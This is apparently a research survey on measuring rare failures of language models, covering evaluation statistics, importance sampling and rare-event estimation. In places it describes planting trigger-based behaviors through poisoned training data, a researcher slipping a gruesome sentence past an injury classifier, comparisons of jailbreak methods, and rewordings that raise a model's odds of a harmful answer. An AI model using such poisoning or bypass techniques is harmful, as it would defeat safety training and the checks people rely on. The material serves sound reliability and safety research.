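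Ordinary data can even strengthen a rare behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a small open model to answer in German whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. After training on 5,000 planted examples alone, it never did. When they mixed the same examples with 100,000 ordinary examples of a similar kind, it answered in German 72 percent of the time when the name appeared, and never when it didn't. They suggest that the ordinary examples provided a needed contrast, because when every example contained the name, nothing in the data showed that the behavior depended on it. Adding unrelated data did not produce the effect on its own.

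These results have limits. Souly and colleagues planted simple behaviors, such as switching to meaningless text, and their largest model was small by current standards. They did not test whether the behaviors would survive realistic safety training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the behaviors. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models retained less of a planted effect after instruction tuning.

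A planted phrase also appears only in the planted documents, so nothing in the ordinary text conflicts with the planted response. An unusual drug interaction, by contrast, resembles many ordinary questions about drugs, so more text about those could either improve the model's answer or make it worse. The experiment therefore shows that a huge amount of additional text can leave a rare behavior unchanged, but not how often this happens with failures that arise naturally.

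### Whether targeted examples can do what volume does not

If 250 documents can change how a model behaves in one narrow situation, a few hundred well-chosen examples might also correct a rare failure. This is an inference, since Souly and colleagues planted failures and did not try to repair natural ones. If it is right, adding targeted data could be far more efficient than adding more data of the usual kind. A situation that appears in one document per billion would turn up 250 times, on average, in 250 billion documents, while someone who already knew about the situation could write 250 documents about it.

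Repairing a failure may be harder than planting one, though, because the planted behavior was a simple response to one exact phrase, while a repair has to work for every form the rare situation might take. Someone also has to know about the situation before it causes harm.

In adversarial training, developers try to meet the last requirement by searching for inputs that make a model fail and then training the model on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). Their system was supposed to add a sentence to a short story without ever introducing an injury. One model wrote possible sentences, and a second, the classifier, rejected any that seemed to involve an injury. They counted a failure whenever the classifier let an injury through.

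The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, and a language model paraphrased them. In a final round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. These steps produced about 18,900 new training examples. Each time the researchers added some, they removed an equal number of ordinary ones, so the experiment changed the type of data without changing the amount.

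| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary samples | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a new failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a new failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Failures became about twice as hard to find, and those that remained were somewhat less severe on average. The failure rate on ordinary samples showed no improvement, but it was already so low that a test of this size could easily have missed an improvement. Much of the system's reliability came from setting the classifier to be extremely cautious, which also made it reject about a quarter of harmless sentences.

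A few months later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research concluded that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. One researcher needed only about 40 minutes to write a sentence describing a gruesome death that the final classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. Redwood suspected that much of the apparent progress came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' examples. Most of those examples were also borderline, so the classifier was trained on few of the worst cases.

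The project is weak evidence against adversarial training in general. The classifier had only 304 million parameters and failed to learn even the adversarial examples it trained on, and Redwood Research did not regard the result as proof that the method can't work. But the project shows that training on thousands of known failures can leave serious failures in place.

More recent experiments are better evidence that targeted examples can teach a general skill. Huang and colleagues generated 10,000 examples of each of their invented tasks and held back half for testing. When the model was large enough and the training examples were frequent enough, it also solved the test examples, so it had learned more than a list of answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent in the training data may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model.

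A few hundred examples may not be enough, however. In the longest runs, a model was trained on about 5,000 examples even at the lowest frequency, one every ten batches, yet small models did not learn the rare tasks. These examples were three tokens long, while Souly and colleagues' planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that a model may also learn little from examples of a rare situation unless its training data include similar ordinary cases for contrast.

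A developer may also have to repeat the search for every new model. Chang and colleagues tested 91 jailbreak methods. In only 27 percent of comparisons, the method that was most effective against a given model was still the most effective after a new training run on the same data. Examples of an old model's failures may well help its successor, but the successor can have other weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

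## How consistency and low failure rates are tested directly

Most benchmarks measure how often a model gets a question right on one try. To measure reliability, an evaluator also has to repeat each question, change details that shouldn't matter, and run enough tests for rare failures to show up. Models that look nearly perfect on one try do noticeably worse on tests like these. Proving that a failure is very rare takes many more tests, especially when the situation rarely comes up.

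### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that require the same skill but change a name, the order of the clauses or a detail of the picture.

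Every model answered each question six times. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers. The stricter score estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which is 16 correct answers in all. A single mistake lowers this score sharply. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of its answers avoid the mistake, so its score for that question is one third. The family's score is the product of the scores for its four questions.

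| Model | Right on one try | Right four times on one question | Right 16 times across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These five models did best, scoring 96 to 98 percent on one try and averaging 86 percent on the stricter score. Claude Fable 5.2, in ninth place, scored 93 percent on one try and 74 percent on the stricter score.

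Any model that makes mistakes will score lower when it has to answer each question correctly 16 times instead of once. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been independent, it would have been right on all 16 tries only 70 percent of the time. It did much better because it was almost always wrong on about 2 percent of the questions and almost always right on the rest. An evaluator could therefore find most of its failures by asking each question once. For the average model, only about half of the shortfall from a perfect 16-try score came from questions it got wrong every time. The rest came from questions it got wrong occasionally, which a single try can easily miss.

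Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do easy tasks, since they solved nearly every family at least once. That standard is weak, because a model that answers any of the four questions correctly once counts as able to solve the family, even if it fails another variant every time. Failures did tend to cluster on one variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 of the family's 89 failures. An evaluator who tried only the other three questions would have thought the task was almost solved.

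In about 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar version of the question. For example, a model might give the standard answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition. Rare situations can cause the same mistake when they closely resemble common ones. But most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On families without pictures, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 percent on the stricter measure.

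More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high increased its stricter score from 55 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual tasks.

The scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered wrong. The test also doesn't show that people are more reliable. People working without tools got 91 percent of the original questions right, even though the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people solved. Nobody tested whether people could answer whole families correctly 16 times in a row.

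### Asking again and asking differently

Repeating a question word for word reveals only some of a model's inconsistency. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gave four models about 400 questions, each in seven equivalent wordings, and collected five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two answers were more likely to be one right and one wrong when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same wording. On a test about common misconceptions, answers from Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, disagreed 6.6 percent of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2 percent when it changed. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1 percent of the questions right, so its answers were nearly always wrong whatever the wording.

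The models in that comparison were small or fairly old, and stronger ones may be less sensitive to wording. Still, the result matters when counting tests, because a thousand answers to one prompt show how reliably a model handles that prompt, but not how reliably it handles the different ways users might describe the same problem.

### Reliability of agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking in a database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapted ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to measure how dependable agents are. They used 12 measures in four groups, and compared the results with model size:

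| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Effect of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs succeed equally often, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts | Often worse |
| Robustness | How much accuracy drops when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Generally better |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and distinguishes successes from failures | Better match with the success rate |
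| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are | Generally better |

The researchers ran 15 models on 165 general tasks involving web browsing and work with files, and on 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. Each model attempted every task five times. Further runs used reworded instructions, changed data formats or tools that failed at random.

The score for consistent results is the average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs per task, an agent scores 1 on a task if all five succeed or all five fail, but only 0.36 if four succeed. A perfect score therefore means that an agent's results are repeatable, not that they are good. Repeatable failures are easier to deal with than unpredictable ones because users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

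Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models are less consistent because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents handled broken tools better than reworded instructions, which is surprising because only the broken tools are a real obstacle. Newer models' stated confidence matched their overall success rates more closely. But on the general tasks, these models did not clearly improve at identifying which of their attempts had failed, which is what a user facing an unusual problem would most need to know.

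The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over two years of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. This finding depends on how the researchers weighted their measures, and it covers only two tests, each with one type of agent software. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study can't show whether reliability has caught up with accuracy in later models. Rabanser and colleagues cite an earlier paper (Zhou and colleagues, Nature, 2024) for the point that a highly capable system can still be unreliable.

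They left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. Severe violations were rare in their tests, but it is hard to tell from 26 customer-service tasks how rare they are in general.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose that a model fails on each query with probability f, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n queries without failing is (1 − f)^n. If f is large, a long run without failures is unlikely. Evaluators usually rule out any value of f that would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time, so the highest value they can't rule out satisfies

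(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

f ≈ 3/n

A hundred tests without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. If an agent completed 26 separate tasks without a severe violation, the true rate of such violations could still be as high as 11 percent.

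The 95 percent confidence level means that a model whose failure rate is above the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. The probability that a particular model's failure rate is below the limit also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

A good model can fail such a test by chance. If its true failure rate is one in a million, ten times better than required, it still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 300,000 queries. An evaluator can allow for this by planning a longer test that permits a failure or two. Supporting the same claim takes about 474,000 queries if one failure is permitted and about 630,000 if two are.

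### When the situation itself is rare

Let p be the share of queries that belong to a rare situation, and let f now be the failure rate that the evaluator wants to rule out within it. The rule of three requires 3/f examples of the situation. Since only a share p of random queries provides one, the evaluator needs about

3 / (p × f)

queries in total. If the situation makes up one query in 10,000 and the evaluator wants to show that the model fails there less than once in 1,000 times, the total is 30 million. About 3,000 of those queries will involve the situation, and the other 29,997,000 reveal nothing about it.

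The evaluator could instead write 3,000 queries about the situation and test the model on those. The rarer the situation, the more queries this avoids. If the situation made up one query in a million, a test on random queries would need 3 billion, but a deliberate test would still need only 3,000. Importance sampling extends this idea by oversampling queries likely to cause failures, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling.

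A deliberate test works only if its queries resemble what users would send. To test whether a model notices a dangerous combination of two drugs, an evaluator might name both clearly and ask whether they are safe together. But a tired doctor might abbreviate one name, mention the other drug three paragraphs earlier, and ask about something else. A model could pass all 3,000 of the evaluator's tests and still miss the danger in the doctor's message.

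Testing 3,000 versions of ten cases also provides much less evidence than testing 3,000 separate cases, since a model may fail every version of a case that the evaluator left out. Even a well-chosen sample may include few examples of a rare case. If 1 percent of the patients taking both drugs also have kidney disease, about 30 of the 3,000 queries will involve one of them. If the model fails none of those 30, its failure rate for these patients could still be as high as about 10 percent.

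### Limits that engineers found earlier

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers took over critical functions in aircraft. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the requirement is so strict. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

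They then calculated what an observer with no earlier knowledge of a system could learn by watching it run. If the system has worked for T hours without failing, the probability that it will work for another t hours is

T / (T + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more. Strong initial confidence in the system could shorten the wait, but that confidence would also need evidence.

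Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a direct test would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

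Testing a program and fixing each fault does not remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system that needed almost 12 times as much total testing to raise its estimated average time between failures by a factor of 3.7. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later tests find rarer faults, and fixing those improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of operation. Any one of these faults is unlikely to appear in a given test, but there can be a great many of them, as with rare text in a training set.

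Each fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only sure way to find out is to run the program for another long period. Replacing a language model with a newly trained one is a far bigger change than fixing one fault. Chang and colleagues' jailbreak tests suggest that an old model's clean record is weak evidence about its successor.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. Engineers could then claim extreme reliability after testing each version a few million times. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Language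 models share weaknesses too. For example, 15 of 18 models failed the same spatial reasoning question. A developer who uses several models to check one another therefore can't calculate the group's failure rate by multiplying the individual rates.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that seldom receive an input but take little time to test. If a system gets one input a month, testing it at ten inputs a second could reach the target in about 16 days instead of a million years. Similarly, a developer can run many copies of a language model at once and take only an afternoon to test a situation that users bring up a few times a year.

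In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible for some systems. Doubts then shift to whether the tests are realistic and whether answers are judged correctly. Judging a language model's answers is particularly hard because they can be wrong in ways that a simple program won't detect.

Kelly and colleagues used a language model to judge answers. An audit using another model found that about 3 percent of the answers marked wrong, or about 0.3 percent of all answers, might have been right. This error rate matters little when models fail several percent of the time. But in a test of 300,000 queries meant to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, it would produce about 900 false alarms, while a model exactly at the limit would fail about three times.

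People could review 900 alarms, but they would be much less likely to find failures the judge had marked correct, because they would have no reason to recheck those answers. The audit didn't check for these failures either, since it covered only answers the judge had marked wrong.

### The record of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show what it takes to collect direct evidence about failures that are rare and serious. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They took human drivers in the United States in 2013 as the standard:

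| What the test has to show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
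| The rate is lower, if it is truly 20 percent lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The first row uses the rule of three. The last row gives the distance a fleet that is 20 percent safer than human drivers must cover to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it is safer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover that distance, 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish the safety of their cars by test-driving alone before releasing them to the public.

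Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, has since collected much of this evidence while carrying passengers. Waymo reports that its cars drove about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. By its estimate, they had 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed.

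Waymo also gives the differences as numbers of crashes, so the totals can be calculated. Its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58, and about 78 crashes with an airbag deployment, where human drivers would have had about 435. The difference in serious crashes is far too large to be luck. A fleet whose true rate was more than about 14 percent of the human rate would have had 3 or fewer serious crashes less than 5 percent of the time.

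This calculation takes Waymo's estimate for human drivers as correct. The company has an interest in the result, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer-reviewed and that federal safety authorities receive the fleet's crash data. An earlier paper, which the journal Traffic Injury Prevention accepted, covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

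The results apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. Quartz notes that the cars travel only on city roads that the company has already mapped, so the results are weak evidence about unmapped country roads. Results from one city also may not hold in another. In September, Waymo made no comparison with human drivers for Atlanta or Mountain View because its cars had driven too few miles there (Waymo, 2025). Its June 2026 analysis included Atlanta for the first time.

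Atlanta accounted for only 8.6 million of the 271 million miles. If human drivers there have serious crashes at the average rate for the five areas, they would have about two over that distance. So even if the cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, that alone would be weak evidence that they are safer than human drivers there.

Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo (2026) counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries, so the 95 percent reduction doesn't apply to deaths alone. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for the weakest of their three claims. Measuring a death rate like that of human drivers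 to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's cars covered roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace they would need more than 40 years to drive that far.

Three serious crashes are also too few to show which situations are still dangerous. They could be isolated accidents, or the cars could have a weakness in situations they have rarely driven in, such as flooded roads at night.

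## How failure rates too small for ordinary sampling are estimated

If a model fails once in a million queries, an evaluator who runs 10,000 ordinary queries will almost certainly see no failures. By the rule of three, that result excludes only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. Researchers have therefore borrowed methods from physics and engineering for finding failures faster and then estimating how often they would happen under the original conditions. These methods all involve running the model or examining its internal state, and none uses the size of its training set.

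### Sampling failures more often than they occur

Importance sampling corrects for the oversampling of likely failures by giving each failure a weight. Let P(x) be the probability of an input x in normal use and Q(x) its probability in the test. With n test inputs, the estimated failure rate is

rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all inputs x on which the model failed

Each failure is weighted by P(x)/Q(x), the probability of question x in normal use divided by its probability in the test. Suppose that one dosing question in 1,000 concerns a patient with kidney disease, and that a model gets 2 percent of those questions wrong and all others right. Its overall failure rate is 2 in 100,000, so a test of 10,000 ordinary questions has an 82 percent chance of including no failures. An evaluator could instead make half of the 10,000 questions about kidney disease, and the model would fail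 on about 100 of them. Kidney questions are 500 times as common in this test as in normal use, so each failure counts as 1/500. The weighted failures add up to about 0.2, and dividing by 10,000 gives about 2 in 100,000, the correct rate.

The estimate is right on average only if every input that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test. Suppose the model also fails on one in 10,000 of the other questions, which makes the true rate about 12 in 100,000. An evaluator who tested only questions about kidney disease would still get 2 in 100,000, about a sixth of the true rate, and could not detect the error from the results.

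Giving the other questions a very small chance of appearing meets the condition but doesn't help much. If they make up 1 percent of the test, there will be about 100 of them, and the model will most likely get them all right, leaving the estimate still about six times too low. In about one test in 100, the model gets one of them wrong. That failure has a weight of nearly 100, so the estimate comes out more than 80 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but an evaluator usually runs only one.

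*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that importance sampling can systematically underestimate failure rates in this way without anyone noticing. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) adds that a test that produces more failures does not necessarily give a better estimate than ordinary sampling.

### Learning where the failures are

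In the kidney example, the evaluator already knew which inputs were likely to cause failures. Kim and colleagues used a method that learns this from observed failures. They wrote nine templates for school arithmetic problems, with blanks for names, objects and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. A formula gives the right answer to every version, so a computer can mark the results. They sampled between 4 and 24 answers to each problem and counted a failure if the majority answer was wrong or there was a tie.

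They then applied the cross-entropy method:

1. Make all the values that can fill a blank equally likely, and draw a batch of problems.
2. Keep the problems that the model got wrong, and give each one the weight P/Q.
3. Calculate each value's share of the weighted failures, and move its sampling probability a tenth of the way toward that share.
4. Repeat this for ten batches.
5. Mix the resulting distribution with the original one, so that at least a tenth of the problems come from the original.
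6. Estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

The mixing gives every problem a chance of appearing and limits each failure's weight to 10. In the juggling problem, 2/7 is one of 31 possible fractions. For the model that had trouble with 2/7, problems using that fraction would rise from 3 percent of the test problems to about 11 percent after one batch and roughly 55 percent after ten.

Kim and colleagues highlighted three cases in which a single value accounted for most of the failures:

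| Model | Problem | Value | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sugar and water in a given ratio | 1 cup of water in the ratio | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Juggling balls of different colors | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvested from a field | An area of 35 | 81% |

The Qwen model often converted cups to teaspoons, although the problem didn't call for it. The Gemini model had trouble multiplying 35 by 43.

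The more the failures clustered, the fewer queries the method needed. On the fruit problem, it needed 156 times fewer queries than ordinary sampling to measure the Gemini model's failure rate with the same precision. That was by far the largest reduction, and it depended on taking a majority vote of 16 answers. With a vote of only four, random mistakes obscured the pattern, and the method needed almost as many queries as ordinary sampling. Across the 17 pairs of model and template with results for the largest majority vote, the median reduction was about 4.6-fold.

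Kim and colleagues found failure rates of 254 and 614 per million on one template, a 2.4-fold difference. These rates are for a majority vote over 16 answers, while users normally get only one answer. With a majority vote over four answers, the Qwen model's rate on that template rose from 614 to about 1,500 per million.

The method gets no information from a batch without failures. Kim and colleagues left nine of the 27 pairs of model and template out of their results. Those nine had no failures in about 100,000 problems, so they are the pairs most likely to have reached five nines. The lowest rate the researchers measured was about 170 failures per million, which is between three and four nines. The paper is about measuring five-nines reliability, but it demonstrates the method only at failure rates at least 17 times higher than the five-nines limit of 10 per million.

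### Estimating a failure without an example

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, formalized the general problem as low probability estimation. Given a model, a distribution of inputs and a definition of failure, the task is to estimate a failure rate too small for random sampling to reveal. They compared two approaches, one that searches for inputs that cause the failure and one that extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs.

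"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three tiny models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were eight types of random sequence, such as English words in no particular order. The "failure" was a harmless event in which the model chose one particular token as the most likely to come next. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each type through each model. They then selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

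Both search methods used importance sampling. The first measured how strongly each possible token in each position pushed the model toward the target, then drew the most effective tokens more often. The second changed one token at a time, so it could find tokens that have an effect only in combination. The first method worked better on the smaller models, and the second worked better on the larger ones.

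The better of the two extrapolation methods records the model's internal state just before it produces an output. It splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then pairs every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 recorded states yield more than four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial states that would produce the target token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

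Searching gave more accurate estimates than extrapolating, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton see promise in extrapolation, because a search fails if nobody can find a triggering input. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit code. It is easy to estimate the probability of a chosen code even though finding an input that produces it is practically impossible, because the codes behave as if random, so each has a chance of about 1 in 2^256.

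### A new score changes the ranking

Search came out ahead partly because of how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, their penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate has a penalty of zero. An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero can't be scored because the formula divides by the estimate.

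Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the search methods often returned zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton had dealt with this by using a formula fitted to the true probabilities to adjust every method's estimates before scoring them. An evaluator can't do that in practice, because the true probability is what they are trying to estimate.

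Parulekar and Liu designed a score that gives a large but finite penalty to an estimate of zero and has a setting for how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also introduced a method that works on internal states. When the score penalized both kinds of error about equally, search no longer led; the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more heavily, the extrapolation method did better than the new one because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator worried about catastrophes could therefore reasonably choose a different method from one who wants to avoid false alarms.

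Even the "true" probabilities in this comparison are uncertain. A target with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability would typically be off by nearly 50 percent. Methods that use internal states can also count states that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as evidence to combine with other tests, not as guaranteed limits.

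### Rare answers to a single query

The methods above vary the input, but a chatbot that picks tokens partly at random can also give thousands of acceptable answers to the same query and then a harmful one. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that any single answer to it shows a given behavior.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small, safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1 to 27 percent.

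To avoid drawing 10,000 answers to every query, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between safe and unsafe examples and added it to the model's activity as it wrote. They then reweighted the unsafe version's answers:

elicitation probability ≈ (1/k) × the sum of P(answer)/Q(answer) over the harmful answers

Here k is the number of answers drawn, P is the original model's probability of writing a given answer, and Q is the unsafe version's. If the original writes a harmful answer once in a million tries and the unsafe version writes it once in 100, that answer's weight is 1/10,000. The researchers could also mix the two models or switch back to the original partway through an answer, which kept the weights from varying too much.

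This method gave estimates close to those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Much smaller estimates are less certain because the researchers checked their results against 10,000 direct samples, in which a one-in-a-million event would probably not appear. The comparison also excluded queries for which direct sampling had found no harmful answer.

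Small changes in wording could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million, which is too small to check by direct sampling. For the most effective rewording, it was 28 percent, which sampling can easily confirm. A low probability of a harmful answer to one request is therefore weak evidence about other requests with the same meaning.

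In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of even rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them more often. They tested the method on two small models, using events whose probabilities they could establish separately, some as low as one in a billion. For the simplest events, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, direct sampling needed on average more than 800 times as much computation as the method, even counting the computation used to train the copy. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95 percent of the estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

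Yang and colleagues warn that the weights observed in a test can't show whether the test missed another way for the failure to happen. Suppose a software agent could destroy a company's data either with a standard delete command or by overwriting files in an unusual script. A copy of the agent trained to use the delete command more often might use the script less often. The test would then contain many failures with similar weights, making the estimate look reliable even though it left out most of the risk from the script.

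### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

Another approach is to approach the rare event in stages. Let F₁, F₂ and so on up to F_m be increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, with F_m as the failure itself. Then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_m given F_(m−1))

If one answer in ten is longer than 500 tokens, one in ten of those is longer than 1,000, and one in ten of those is longer than 20,000, the probability of an answer longer than 20,000 tokens is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000. Each of these one-in-ten rates can be measured with a modest number of queries.

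Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this idea in a method called RareTrap, mainly to study extremely long answers, which waste computing power. RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest answers. It makes small random changes to these prompts to find 900 more whose answers are at least as long as the shortest answer from the 100. It then repeats the process with a higher length threshold. Each further tenfold drop in probability requires about 900 more queries, whereas direct sampling would need ten times as many queries as before.

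In one experiment with Qwen3-14B, a tenth of the answers reached 440 tokens, a tenth of the next group reached 645, and about 33 percent of the group after that reached 20,000. The estimated probability of an answer reaching 20,000 tokens was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.33 percent. The whole run took 2,800 queries.

RareTrap needs only a model's answers, so the researchers could also test commercial models whose internal workings are secret. They estimated that GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3 percent of prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 0.03 percent, both at high reasoning settings. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts to Claude, so Claude's figure partly reflects the filter.

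The prompts were unlike anything most users would write. RareTrap generates random numbers and converts them into strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a chosen language model. Taking the vocabulary from a different model changes the prompts, and sometimes has a large effect on the estimate. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimated probability of an extremely long answer was 54.5 percent with one set of prompts and 0.93 percent with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the estimates for comparing models under the same conditions, not as rates to expect in normal use. They claim accuracy only within the range they could check by direct sampling.

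Splitting works best when there is a measure of how close an answer is to failure, such as its length. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used a readability formula as such a measure, with a different sampling method, to study how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Many important failures have no such measure. For example, a model that gives a correct dose with less confidence isn't necessarily closer to giving a dangerous one.

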